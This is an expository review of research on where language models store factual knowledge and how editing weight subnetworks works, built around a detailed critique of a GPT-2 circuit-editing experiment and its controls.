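# Locating and editing factual knowledge in subnetworks of language models

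## Facts, parameters and edits in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "Paris is located in", a good model assigns most of the probability to "France". Training gives the model this fact by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The fact is therefore stored in the weights in some form, and a line of research tries to find out where. The usual method is to change a subset of the weights and compare the result with the effect of changing other weights.

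A *subnetwork* is the chosen subset of weights, and its *complement* is all the other weights. A *mask* records the choice as a list with a one or a zero for each weight or component. A *localization* is any procedure that identifies the weights or components responsible for a fact or a behaviour.

Researchers write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is located in, France), so that they can count facts. The same triplet can be expressed in different wordings, so "Paris is a city in" and "The country where you find Paris is" should both be completed with "France". A model can get one wording right and another wrong, so careful experiments use several wordings per fact.

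Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict one token at a time. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). For example, if a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.9 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45.

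### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers. The small version of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is convenient to analyze. It represents each token in the prompt as a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, the sum of one row from a table of tokens and one row from a table of positions. Twelve layers then each compute something from the vectors and add the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds remains in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the model makes its prediction from the final total.

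Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It has to, because in "Paris is located in" the prediction comes from the position of the word "in", whose embedding has nothing to do with Paris. The block consists of twelve heads, and each head computes, for position i,

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O, summed over all positions j up to i.

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, and a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Two other matrices, the query and key weights (QK), determine these shares by scoring how well each pair of positions matches. The value and output weights (VO) determine what the head copies from a position. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two functions are separable, which is why an experimenter can train either set of weights and leave the other unchanged.

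The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function g to each of them, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to 768:

FF(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out.

The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.

The model applies LayerNorm before each block and once more after the last one. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each of the 768 coordinates by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for unembedding as for the token embeddings, so the output step adds no parameters.

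Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, went through the small model matrix by matrix and arrived at 124,439,808 parameters. Grouped by part, they come to this:

| Part | Count | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | (50,257 + 1,024) × 768 | 39,383,808 | 31.6% |
| Attention | 12 × 2,362,368 | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| Feed-forward | 12 × 4,722,432 | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
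| LayerNorm | 25 × 1,536 | 38,400 | 0.03% |

The attention weights split evenly, with about 14.2 million each for QK and VO. Feed-forward layers hold two thirds of the parameters in the twelve layers, the share often quoted for transformers, but less than half of the model's total, because embeddings account for a large share of a model this small.

These proportions matter when choosing a mask, because two subnetworks with the same number of weights can have very different effects. A random mask over 5% of GPT-2 small selects about 6.2 million weights, of which only about 1,900 belong to LayerNorm. Yet each LayerNorm scale multiplies one coordinate of the vector at every position in the text, while each feed-forward weight connects one coordinate to one neuron.

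### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea that facts live in the feed-forward layers began with an observation about the formula. Write k_i for the weights leading into neuron i and v_i for the weights leading out of it. The layer then becomes

FF(x) = Σ g(x · k_i) · v_i,

which is almost the formula of a key-value memory, an older design that compares an input with a list of keys and returns a sum of the matching values. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what such memories would contain. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected for each key the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns. They found at least one for every key, 3.6 on average. Keys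 in the lower layers mostly went with surface features such as a shared last word, and keys in the upper layers with topics, for instance television shows.

The results for the values were less clear. Geva and colleagues turned each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the one that actually followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values did not predict the next token in this sense. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer. The layer's output blended them, and in at least 68% of cases its top prediction was not the top prediction of any single memory in the layer. The patterns were also not facts such as the capital of Ireland, but features of the text such as "ends with a time range".

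Later work interpreted the formula in two ways, both described in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026). The first treats each neuron as a separate key, as Geva and colleagues did. The second treats the whole pattern of activations as one key, which W_out maps to a value. ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single feed-forward matrix, is based on the second interpretation.

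Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took the per-neuron reading and applied it to facts. Their model was BERT, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and their data were 27,738 facts with about nine wordings each. For every feed-forward neuron they asked how much the probability of the correct answer depends on it. They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value w in 20 small steps and added up the gradient of the probability P along the way:

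attribution = w · ∫ ∂P(αw)/∂w dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum for most wordings of a fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864. They adjusted how many wordings had to share a neuron until the average fell between two and five, so the small number partly reflects that choice.

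Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The thresholds used to select the neurons did not guarantee effects of this size. When Dai and colleagues instead selected about as many neurons for high activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.5%. They also tried to rewrite facts by changing the outgoing weights of the knowledge neurons, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never did when they edited an equal number of random neurons in the same way.

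That is evidence that the location of the edit matters, but it is weaker evidence that the fact is stored there. A large push towards "Italy" can only work through a neuron that is active on the prompt, and a random neuron may well be inactive. Highly active neurons would have been a better comparison, but Dai and colleagues used those for the suppression test and not for the edits.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, challenged the interpretation. They ran the same search on BERT for grammar instead of facts, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", and it worked just as well. It found one neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, and also of "scattered",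 which is not plural but often appears next to plural nouns. Yet suppressing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They concluded that feed-forward weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

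The finding that grammar localizes like facts shows that the search picks up anything that moves the output towards a particular word. A hit therefore does not by itself identify a stored fact, but this is no reason to think that facts are stored elsewhere. The low success rates, however, are evidence against the claim that a handful of neurons holds the fact, though the feed-forward layers as a whole may still hold it.

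### What counts as a successful edit

An *edit* is a change to a model's weights meant to make it state a new fact, in place of an old one or in addition to it. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal edited model as one that answers differently on the target fact and exactly as before on every other fact. Nobody can check every other fact, so in practice researchers use three tests on samples.

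After an edit, the model should give the new answer both to the prompt used for the edit (reliability, or efficacy) and to rewordings of that prompt (generality). Neighbouring facts should stay the same. For example, an edit that moves Paris to Italy should leave Lyon in France. Niu and colleagues call this last requirement locality. Benz and colleagues call it specificity and use "locality" for an edit that changes few weights.

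Together, these three tests are still a fairly weak standard. Niu and colleagues report a further test from earlier work, called portability. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods scored about 90% on paraphrases and about 50% on portability. Niu and colleagues added a reversal test. They edited GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model counted above, to make Rome the capital of Canada, but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

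Many experiments measure how probable the new answer has become, rather than whether it is the most probable answer. They report the negative log probability, −ln p, which is lower when the answer is more probable. Suppose that after "Paris is located in" a model gives France a probability of 0.80 and Italy 0.01. The scores are −ln 0.80 = 0.22 for France and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 for Italy. If an edit raises Italy's probability to 0.60 and lowers France's to 0.20, Italy's score falls to 0.51 and France's rises to 1.61.

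Because of the logarithm, negative log probability can improve greatly even when an edit fails. If an edit raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.0001 to 0.001, its negative log probability drops from 9.21 to 6.91, but the model still answers "France", so the count of right answers doesn't change.

### Four experiments on one subnetwork

Papers describe at least four procedures as testing a subnetwork, but these procedures measure different things. A model with three weights that classifies cities as French or Italian is enough to show this. The model adds weights *b* and *c* for every city, and also adds weight *a* when the prompt names Paris. If the sum is *s*, the model assigns France a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) and Italy the rest. After training, *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, so the sum is 5 for Paris and 1 for Lyon.

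| What the experimenter does | a, b, c | P(France), Paris | P(France), Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 1, 0 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| Runs *a* alone, the rest at zero | 4, 0, 0 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Removes *a* | 0, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Trains only *a* towards Italy | −5, 1, 0 | 0.018 | 0.731 |
| Trains only *c* towards Italy | 4, 1, −9 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Trains all three towards Italy | 1, −2, −3 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
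| Copies the trained *a* into the original | 1, 1, 0 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Copies the trained *b* and *c* into the original | 4, −2, −3 | 0.269 | 0.007 |

Running a subnetwork alone tests whether its weights can produce the answer without the rest of the network, a property called sufficiency. Weight *a* passes this test, but so does *b*, which alone favours France at 0.731, so a sufficient subnetwork need not be unique. Researchers call a subnetwork that passes the test for a whole task a *circuit*.

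Removing the subnetwork tests whether it is necessary. Without *a*, the model still outputs France for Paris, but with less confidence, so *a* is necessary for the confidence but not for the answer. Removing *a* is the same as keeping only its complement, so one run tests both whether *a* is necessary and whether its complement is sufficient. Both tests are less reliable in a real transformer than in the toy model because zero is not a neutral value there. For example, setting a LayerNorm scale to zero removes a coordinate for the entire block that follows, so the model may fail because it is broken rather than because it has lost a fact.

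Training the subnetwork while the rest stays frozen at its normal values, and goes on working, measures *plasticity*: how readily a set of weights takes up something new. In practice a mask does the freezing. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, write the update as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · m · ∇L,

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and the mask m is zero for every weight that must not move. In the toy, training *a* makes the model put Paris in Italy. So does training *c*, and *c* was zero: it had contributed nothing to the old fact. A successful edit at some place therefore shows that a change there can override the old answer. It does not show that the old answer came from there.

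Freezing the other parameters is easy to confuse with setting them to zero during training, but the results can be opposite. Suppose *a* is trained with *b* and *c* set to zero, and training stops at *a* = −0.5. The subnetwork alone then favours Italy, with a probability of 0.62. Restoring *b* brings the sum to +0.5, so the model favours France.

In a transplant, the experimenter fine-tunes the whole model on the new fact, then copies only some of the changed weights into the original model to find where ordinary training put the change. When all three toy weights train on Paris, they receive equal gradients, so each changes by −3. Copying *a* alone does not produce the new answer, but copying *b* and *c* does. The removal test correctly shows that the old fact depends mostly on *a*, and the transplant correctly shows that the new one depends mostly on *b* and *c*.

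*Stability* is how much of the model's existing knowledge survives when a set of weights is trained. In the Lyon column, the model still places Lyon in France after training *a*, but after training *c* it places Lyon in Italy along with Paris. Zhang and colleagues describe severe loss of existing knowledge, called catastrophic forgetting, as a familiar problem when models learn new tasks one after another. Plasticity and stability need separate measurements because training *a* and training *c* taught the model the new fact equally well but had different effects on what it already knew.

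Each of these numbers has to be compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes what the number means. The complement is the natural baseline for asking whether a fact depends more on the weights inside a subnetwork than on those outside it, but it is often a different size. A 5% subnetwork of GPT-2 small has 6.2 million weights and its complement has 118 million. The toy model shows how this difference in size misleads. Before any training, the negative log probability of Italy for Paris is 5.01. One training step of size 1 lowers it to 4.02 if only *a* is trained, and to 3.06 if *b* and *c* are trained. The complement looks more plastic only because it has two weights. Training *b* alone, which matches *a* in size, also gives 4.02. The three weights are equally plastic, although the old fact depends on *a*, *b* and *c* in the ratio 4 to 1 to 0.

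Comparing the subnetwork with a random set of weights tests whether the localization did any better than picking weights blindly. Removing or training almost any large set of weights affects a model, so without this control an effect may have nothing to do with which weights were chosen. The random set should be the same size as the subnetwork, but even then it may contain different types of weights. For example, a uniform random draw from GPT-2 small contains hardly any LayerNorm scales, so it is a poor match for a subnetwork rich in them. Matching the number of weights drawn from each type of component removes that difference, and any remaining difference in effect is better evidence about the particular weights that the localization chose.

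## Editing a GPT-2 subnetwork and its complement

Ge and colleagues trained masks that divide the weights of GPT-2 small into a circuit and its complement. They then fine-tuned one part at a time on false statements such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog" and measured how probable the false answer became. Edits to the complement succeeded, while edits to the circuit almost entirely failed. Ge and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit holds the old knowledge and resists changes to it. The gap is far too large to be noise, but the way they made the masks and ran the edits allows other explanations.

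### Training a mask

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, too many to try every subset, so mask training uses gradient descent to find the circuit. Each weight gets an extra number, its logit *l*, and a higher logit makes the weight more likely to belong to the circuit. Training updates the logits and keeps the weights fixed.

Ge and colleagues used two losses. The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit, running without the other weights, gives the same answers as the full model:

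L_F = −(1/N) Σ log p(ŷ_i | x_i), summed over the N training examples.

Here x_i is an example, ŷ_i is the full model's answer to it, and p is the probability that the circuit assigns to that answer. Since the target is the model's own answer, a faithful circuit repeats the model's mistakes. The sparseness loss is the average of σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e^−*l*) over all weights, which is low when most logits are strongly negative.

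The difficulty is that a mask consists of zeros and ones. A small change to a logit usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero and training has nothing to follow. Ge and colleagues adopted a solution from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. At each training step it draws two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1 for every weight and computes a score:

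s = σ((*l* − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

The mask is one if s is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. The temperature τ controls how close the scores come to 0 and 1. The random term follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, so the mask is one with probability σ(*l*). A weight with a logit of 2 stays in the circuit in 88% of draws, and a weight with a logit of −2 in 12%. The sparseness loss therefore averages σ(*l*) to get the expected share of weights that the circuit keeps. Ge and colleagues name the hard-concrete distribution, a close relative that stretches the scores slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips them, so some are exactly 0 or 1.

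The remaining piece is the straight-through estimator. The model runs with the hard mask, but the gradient passes through the soft score. Yu and colleagues write it as

m = [1(s > 0.5) − s] + s,

where the program treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. If s is 0.7, the bracket is 0.3 and the mask is exactly 1, yet its gradient is the gradient of s. Training can therefore raise or lower the logit. Ge and colleagues continued until the circuit had shrunk to a preset share of the weights, such as 50% or 5%.

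Yu and colleagues also used a third loss, for completeness, which is low when the complement spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. This loss encourages the circuit to include everything useful for the task. In a weights-only version of their method, masks for 12 relations, covering 9,543 facts, kept 3.6% of the weights. The resulting circuits reached 98.2% accuracy, while the complements answered 0.68% of the questions correctly. Ge and colleagues list only faithfulness and sparseness losses, which allow a useful weight to stay in the complement if the circuit works without it.

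### The facts and the source tasks

The edits came from HierarchyData, a set of 198 statements that each say one thing is a kind of another. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, introduced the dataset. Half of the cases are at a specific level of the hierarchy and half are at an abstract level. For example, a specific edit changes a British Shorthair from a kind of cat to a kind of dog, and an abstract edit changes a cat from a kind of animal to a kind of plant.

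The masks came from classification tasks. In the hierarchy task, the model labelled statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal" as true or false. Eight tasks tested whether determiners agree with nouns, as "those" agrees with "horses". Some of these used irregular nouns, and some put an adjective between the determiner and the noun. Five more tasks used questions about behaviour from a collection of evaluations written by language models, on subjects such as risk aversion, extraversion and willingness to use many resources.

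The circuits did these tasks fairly well. The hierarchy circuit was right in 84% of cases with 5% of the weights and in 88% with half of them. Two grammar circuits scored between 87% and 91%. The risk-aversion circuit scored 94% at both sizes. The extraversion circuit scored 97% with 5% of the weights and 87% with half.

Ge and colleagues then removed the classification head, the output layer that chooses between labels, and restored the ordinary one that predicts the next token. They had trained the masks only on choosing labels, so predicting the next token does test transfer, even for the hierarchy circuit, whose training data covered the same facts.

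### What happened before and after editing

Before any edit, Ge and colleagues measured the negative log probability of the true object, "cat" for the British Shorthair. It was significantly lower for the hierarchy circuit than for its complement, and the same was true of a circuit from one of the grammar tasks. Both circuits contained half of the weights. Two random halves did not differ significantly, and no circuit did better than the full model.

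They then fine-tuned each part on the false object with stochastic gradient descent and the masked update given earlier. The complements did far better than the circuits for both the hierarchy and the grammar task. Random halves again resembled each other, and the full model did best of all. The paper gives medians for five circuit sizes, which convert to probabilities as follows:

| Share of weights in the circuit | Circuit edited: median score | Probability of new answer | Complement edited: median score | Probability of new answer |
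|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.78 | 0.042% | 0.0126 | 98.7% |
| 35% | 8.10 | 0.030% | 0.0999 | 90.5% |
| 25% | 8.28 | 0.025% | 0.0997 | 90.5% |
| 15% | 9.30 | 0.009% | 0.0985 | 90.6% |
| 5% | 9.37 | 0.009% | 0.0981 | 90.7% |

At the even split, the new answer was more than 2,000 times as probable after editing the complement as after editing the circuit. The circuit edits failed outright, leaving the new answer's probability not far above the 0.002% it would have if all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were equally probable.

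The complement scores are also odd, because four of the five lie between 0.098 and 0.100 even though the complements range from 65% to 95% of the model. Most likely, training stopped once the loss fell below 0.1, and the 50% run used a lower threshold. Ge and colleagues describe no such rule, so this is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the complement scores mostly reflect where training stopped, and the eightfold difference between 0.0126 and 0.0999 is unrelated to how plastic the complements are.

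Ge and colleagues suggested that the full model did best because the circuit and the complement work together when the model learns new knowledge. But the complement alone already gave the new answer a median probability of 98.7%, so working together could add little. The full model also has twice as many weights to train, which could explain its advantage.

### "Confirmation bias"

Ge and colleagues called the circuits' resistance to editing "confirmation bias", after the human tendency to reject hypotheses that conflict with prior beliefs. They reason that the old knowledge probably makes the edit hard, because the circuit is harder to edit than its complement and also gives the old answer a higher probability. They add that task circuits "might indicate the knowledge storage locations".

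The training loss only partly supports this idea. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each token's score before softmax is the token's current probability minus its target probability. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.001, and the target is "dog". The gradient is 0.9 for "cat" and −0.999 for "dog", so a training step lowers the score of "cat" and raises the score of "dog". In a network that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, the gradient for "dog" is almost the same, at −0.99998. The scores have further to move when the old answer is strong, but the gradient for the new answer is not meaningfully smaller.

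What matters more is how strongly the trainable weights affect those scores. For a small step, the masked update lowers the loss by approximately

η · Σ m_k · g_k²,

where η is the step size, g_k is the gradient for weight k and m_k is its mask. A part of the network is easy to edit, at least at the start, if its squared gradients add up to a large number. It may have large gradients whether or not it holds the old fact, as the weight *c* in the toy model did. Measuring this sum for the circuit and the complement would have helped to show why one of them resisted.

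The step size could be another cause. If it is too large for a particular subnetwork, each update overshoots and the loss can rise or stay high, which would look just like resistance to editing. Ge and colleagues kept the same hyperparameters across circuit sizes and report only final scores, so their results don't show whether a circuit barely changed or its training became unstable. Testing a few step sizes on each subnetwork and plotting the loss during training would distinguish these cases.

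### Were the other weights zero?

Ge and colleagues write that the weights outside the edited part are "maintained at zero throughout the training process" by setting their gradients to zero. But a zero gradient only freezes a weight at its current value. Making those weights zero requires first multiplying the model's weights by the mask, and the update formula does not include that step. The paper's description therefore fits both an experiment in which the other weights keep their original values and one in which they are zero.

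The other weights must have been zero in the measurements before editing, because otherwise the circuit, the complement and the full model would all have been the same unedited GPT-2, with identical scores. The wording suggests they were also zero during the edits, since Ge and colleagues add that the masked weights should not affect the model's behaviour.

The medians are weak evidence for the same conclusion. If the other weights had kept their normal values, every edit would have started from the same intact model. Training on the new answer normally makes it more probable, so a final median of 9.37 for the 5% circuit would mean the intact model started at about 9.37 or higher. GPT-2 would have given these false objects a median probability of less than 0.01% before the edits. That is possible for objects chosen to be false, but it seems low for words as common as "dog" and "plant".

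If the other weights were zero, the experiment compared two damaged networks, each trained on its own. The networks differed before the edits, and Ge and colleagues do not report how probable the *new* answer was in each at that point, so a final score of 7.78 could be a large improvement or none. It is also unclear whether the edit would hold in the full GPT-2, because restoring the missing weights can reverse an answer that a subnetwork gives alone.

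If the other weights instead stayed at their normal values, the experiment measured plasticity in the usual sense. The failure of the circuit edits is then more surprising, because they did not make "dog" likely even with the rest of the model intact.

### Size and the missing control

Only the even split compares parts of equal size. The complement of a 5% circuit has 19 times as many weights as the circuit. By the formula for the first step, the complement's loss would fall 19 times as fast as the circuit's if the average squared gradient were the same in both.

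The circuits in the table become harder to edit as they shrink from 50% to 5% of the weights, which Ge and colleagues interpreted as stronger "confirmation bias". Size could also explain this trend, because a random 5% of the weights should be harder to edit than a random 50%. Editing random sets of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% would show how much of the trend comes from size alone.

The random control they did run, at 50%, compared two random halves of the model. The halves scored the same, as expected, since they have no systematic difference. This rules out a fault in the procedure that favours whichever half counts as the complement, but it does not show how the trained circuit compares with a random set of the same size. If a random half takes up the new fact as well as the complement does, then something about the circuit makes it resistant to the edit. If a random half does as badly as the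 circuit, then the complement is unusual, and the first thing to explain is why it takes up the fact so much better.

### The "ideal circuit"

Ge and colleagues used "ideal circuit" to mean a circuit that holds all the knowledge needed for a task, and asked how large it would be. They expected such a circuit to be the hardest to edit. Since the 5% circuit was harder to edit than the 50% one, they judged it closer to the ideal.

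Ge and colleagues then used the scores from before the edits to estimate the ideal circuit size. Of the circuits they compared, the 5% circuit gave the true answers the highest probability. They thought the 50% circuit might have scored lower because it contains irrelevant weights that add noise. But the complement of the 5% circuit did better than the complement of the 50% circuit, so they inferred that some important weights must lie outside the 5% circuit and put the ideal size between 5% and 50%.

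This last step has the same problem with size. Removing 5% of a model leaves much more of it than removing 50%, so the first remainder should predict better even if both removals were random. The two criteria also conflict, because resistance to editing was still rising at 5%, which on its own would suggest an ideal circuit of 5% or less. Ge and colleagues knew from the work on knowledge-critical subnetworks that some circuits contain under 1% of a model's weights. They proposed that such small circuits reproduce a function, while the ideal circuit also needs weights for the knowledge behind it. Their experiments do not test that distinction.

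The idea of an ideal circuit also assumes that each task has only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in GPT-2. They masked the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of individual weights. After finding one circuit for a task, they trained another mask with an added penalty for every connection it shared with the first.

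One of their tasks was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found two circuits that both did this perfectly, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. The two shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected by chance for circuits of these sizes. For determiner-noun agreement, the kind of grammar task that Ge and colleagues used, two circuits scored 100% and 96.2% and shared 5.8% of their combined connections.

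The penalty was not essential. Chen and colleagues also trained 20 circuits for the agreement task without it, each from a different random starting point. Mask training found a workable circuit each time, usually a different one. The circuits averaged 489 connections and 96.7% accuracy, but of the 3,134 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 17 appeared in all 20.

Their results also show that a complement can contain almost all of a mechanism that works on its own and still fail at the task. The complement of the first circuit for the "Mary and John" task contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but was 46% accurate, about the same as guessing between the two names. This may be partly because the training included a loss that pushed the complement to fail. Chen and colleagues edited no facts, and connections are much coarser units than weights, so their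 results do not replicate the GPT-2 editing experiment. But they weaken the argument that if the complement gives the true answer a lower probability, it does not contain the fact.

Ge and colleagues' significance test compared a circuit with its complement over 198 facts, so the difference would probably hold for more facts of this kind. The test does not show whether another circuit for the same task, found from another random start, would resist edits in the same way. The similar results from several source tasks are some evidence that it would, but testing several masks per task would provide stronger evidence.

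### Why a grammar circuit behaves like a fact circuit

Like the hierarchy circuit, the circuit for determiner-noun agreement gave the true hierarchy facts a higher probability than its complement did, and was harder to edit. Ge and colleagues concluded that circuits for grammar may be relevant to how the model stores knowledge. They also wrote that the circuits for behaviour questions seem to contain substantial factual knowledge.

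A simpler explanation is that all these circuits contain weights that the model needs for almost any text. To choose between "those horses" and "that horses", a circuit has to represent the words, carry information between positions and produce sensible final scores. Completing "A British Shorthair is a kind of" requires the same steps. A complement that lacks these weights would do worse on the facts even if it had every weight specific to cats. There is no obvious reason why weights selected for questions about extraversion should include the weights that store what a British Shorthair is.

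The overlap between the circuits partly fits this explanation. Two unrelated masks that each keep 5% of the weights should share 5% of their members by chance, and random masks did. The trained 5% circuits shared 13% to 18%, or roughly 0.8 to 1.1 million of each circuit's 6.2 million weights, compared with 0.3 million by chance. The hierarchy, grammar and risk-aversion circuits that kept 50% of the weights shared 58% to 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

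The circuits therefore share some weights, but any two 5% circuits have less than a fifth of their weights in common. The overlap also depends only loosely on the subject of the task. Ge and colleagues noted that two nearly identical grammar tasks sometimes had quite different circuits, while the risk-aversion circuit overlapped more with the others than most did. Yu and colleagues found a clearer pattern among their grammar circuits, where variants of determiner-noun agreement overlapped by 4.7% to 6.1% and different kinds of agreement by 0.9% to 2.7%. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of shared weights by the number of weights in at least one of the two circuits. By this measure, 13% to 18% would be about 7% to 10%.

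Two further experiments would help determine whether the circuit does better on the facts because it stores them or because its weights are important in general. One is to run the circuit and the complement on ordinary text unrelated to the source task or the hierarchy. If the circuit also predicts that text better, general importance would be enough to explain its advantage on the facts. The other is to remove only the weights that the grammar, behaviour and hierarchy circuits share, and see how much of the difference disappears.

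### LayerNorm and the embeddings

Ge and colleagues reported what they called a surprising discovery: LayerNorm makes up a larger share of the circuits than attention or feed-forward layers do. They based this on the following figures:

| Layer type | Grammar, 5% | Hierarchy, 5% | Grammar, 50% | Hierarchy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4% | 4% | 30% | 47% |
| Feed-forward | 5% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
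| LayerNorm | 37% | 37% | 63% | 62% |

These percentages must be the share of each layer type that the circuit includes. They cannot be shares of the circuit, because the last column adds up to 159%. Also, if LayerNorm made up 37% of the 6.2 million weights in the 5% circuit, the circuit would have 2.3 million LayerNorm weights, but GPT-2 small has only 38,400. The circuit includes 37% of those, or about 14,200, which is 0.2% of the circuit. It also includes about 2.8 million feed-forward weights and 1.1 million attention weights.

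A LayerNorm weight was still about seven times as likely to be in a 5% circuit as the average weight. One would expect this from the losses. The sparseness loss penalizes every weight equally, and a LayerNorm scale affects one coordinate of the vector at every position, so keeping it has a large benefit for the same penalty. Its high rate of selection shows that the circuit needs it to run, but not that it stores anything. LayerNorm also cannot explain why the circuits overlap. Two 5% circuits that each include a random 37% of the LayerNorm weights would share about 5,300 of them, less than 0.1% of either circuit.

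Feed-forward layers have twice as many weights as attention layers, so a circuit can contain more feed-forward weights even when it includes a similar share of each. The 5% hierarchy circuit of Ge and colleagues, for example, has about two and a half times as many feed-forward as attention weights, although it includes nearly the same share of both. Yu and colleagues observed that their circuits for facts retained many more feed-forward than attention weights, especially in the lower layers, and took this as support for the idea that feed-forward layers act as memories. The difference in layer size could account for at least part of what they observed.

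The table leaves out the embeddings, which make up almost a third of the model's weights, and this raises a problem for the grammar comparison. Ge and colleagues write that they trained a mask for every trainable weight, so a 50% circuit should contain half of GPT-2 small's weights, or 62.2 million. According to the table, the 50% grammar circuit includes 8.5 million from attention, 17.0 million from feed-forward layers and a negligible number from LayerNorm, 25.5 million in total. The other 36.7 million would have to come from the embeddings, which have 39.4 million. This inference relies on rounded percentages, but even allowing for the rounding, the grammar circuit would contain between 92% and 94% of the embedding weights. The same calculation gives 52% for the hierarchy circuit.

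Alternatively, the masks may have left out the embeddings, as those of Yu and colleagues did. The hierarchy circuit would then have 49% of the remaining weights, as it should, but the grammar circuit would have only 30%. This conflicts with the overlap Ge and colleagues report, which is 61% of either circuit's weights and so requires the two circuits to be the same size. But if the masks did include the embeddings, it is hard to see why training would keep nearly all of them for a grammar task, when most of the vocabulary never occurs in its examples. The table may also contain an error.

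On either reading, the "50%" grammar circuit and its complement are not comparable halves. If the mask covered the embeddings, the complement had about 7% of them and the rest were set to zero, so it had almost no information about which words were in the prompt. That alone would explain its poor scores before editing. If the mask did not cover the embeddings, the complement had 70% of the trainable weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, which would help explain why it was easier to edit. Either way, it had more than twice as many of these weights as the circuit, so any difference in plasticity between layer types, which experiments in 2026 measured directly, could also affect the comparison. The hierarchy circuit does not have this problem, so its result is stronger.

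### What else the edit changed

Ge and colleagues report only the probability of the new answer after the prompt used for the edit. They did not test paraphrases, such as asking what kind of animal a British Shorthair is, or neighbouring facts, such as whether a Siamese is still a kind of cat. Because fine-tuning used a single short statement, it could achieve an excellent score by making "dog" more likely after "is a kind of", whatever the subject.

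Because the complement is easier to edit, Ge and colleagues suggested that developers might remove biases by editing it and leaving the circuit alone, which would preserve the model's behaviour on the circuit's task. They said this still needed to be validated. Leaving the circuit's weights unchanged does not guarantee the same behaviour, because the complement's output passes into the circuit in later layers and also adds directly to the final prediction. In the toy model, training only *c* left *a* and *b* unchanged but still made the model place Lyon in Italy.

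*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), by Yao and colleagues, gives a reason to expect something similar in real models. They compared a model's circuits before and after edits to its feed-forward layers. Fine-tuning tended to write the new fact directly into the trained component, whose output then dominated later components. They suggested that edits may add a signal to the existing circuit without changing what the model has stored. If the edits to the GPT-2 complements worked this way, their success shows that the complement can override the old answer, but the old fact could still be stored anywhere, including in the complement itself.

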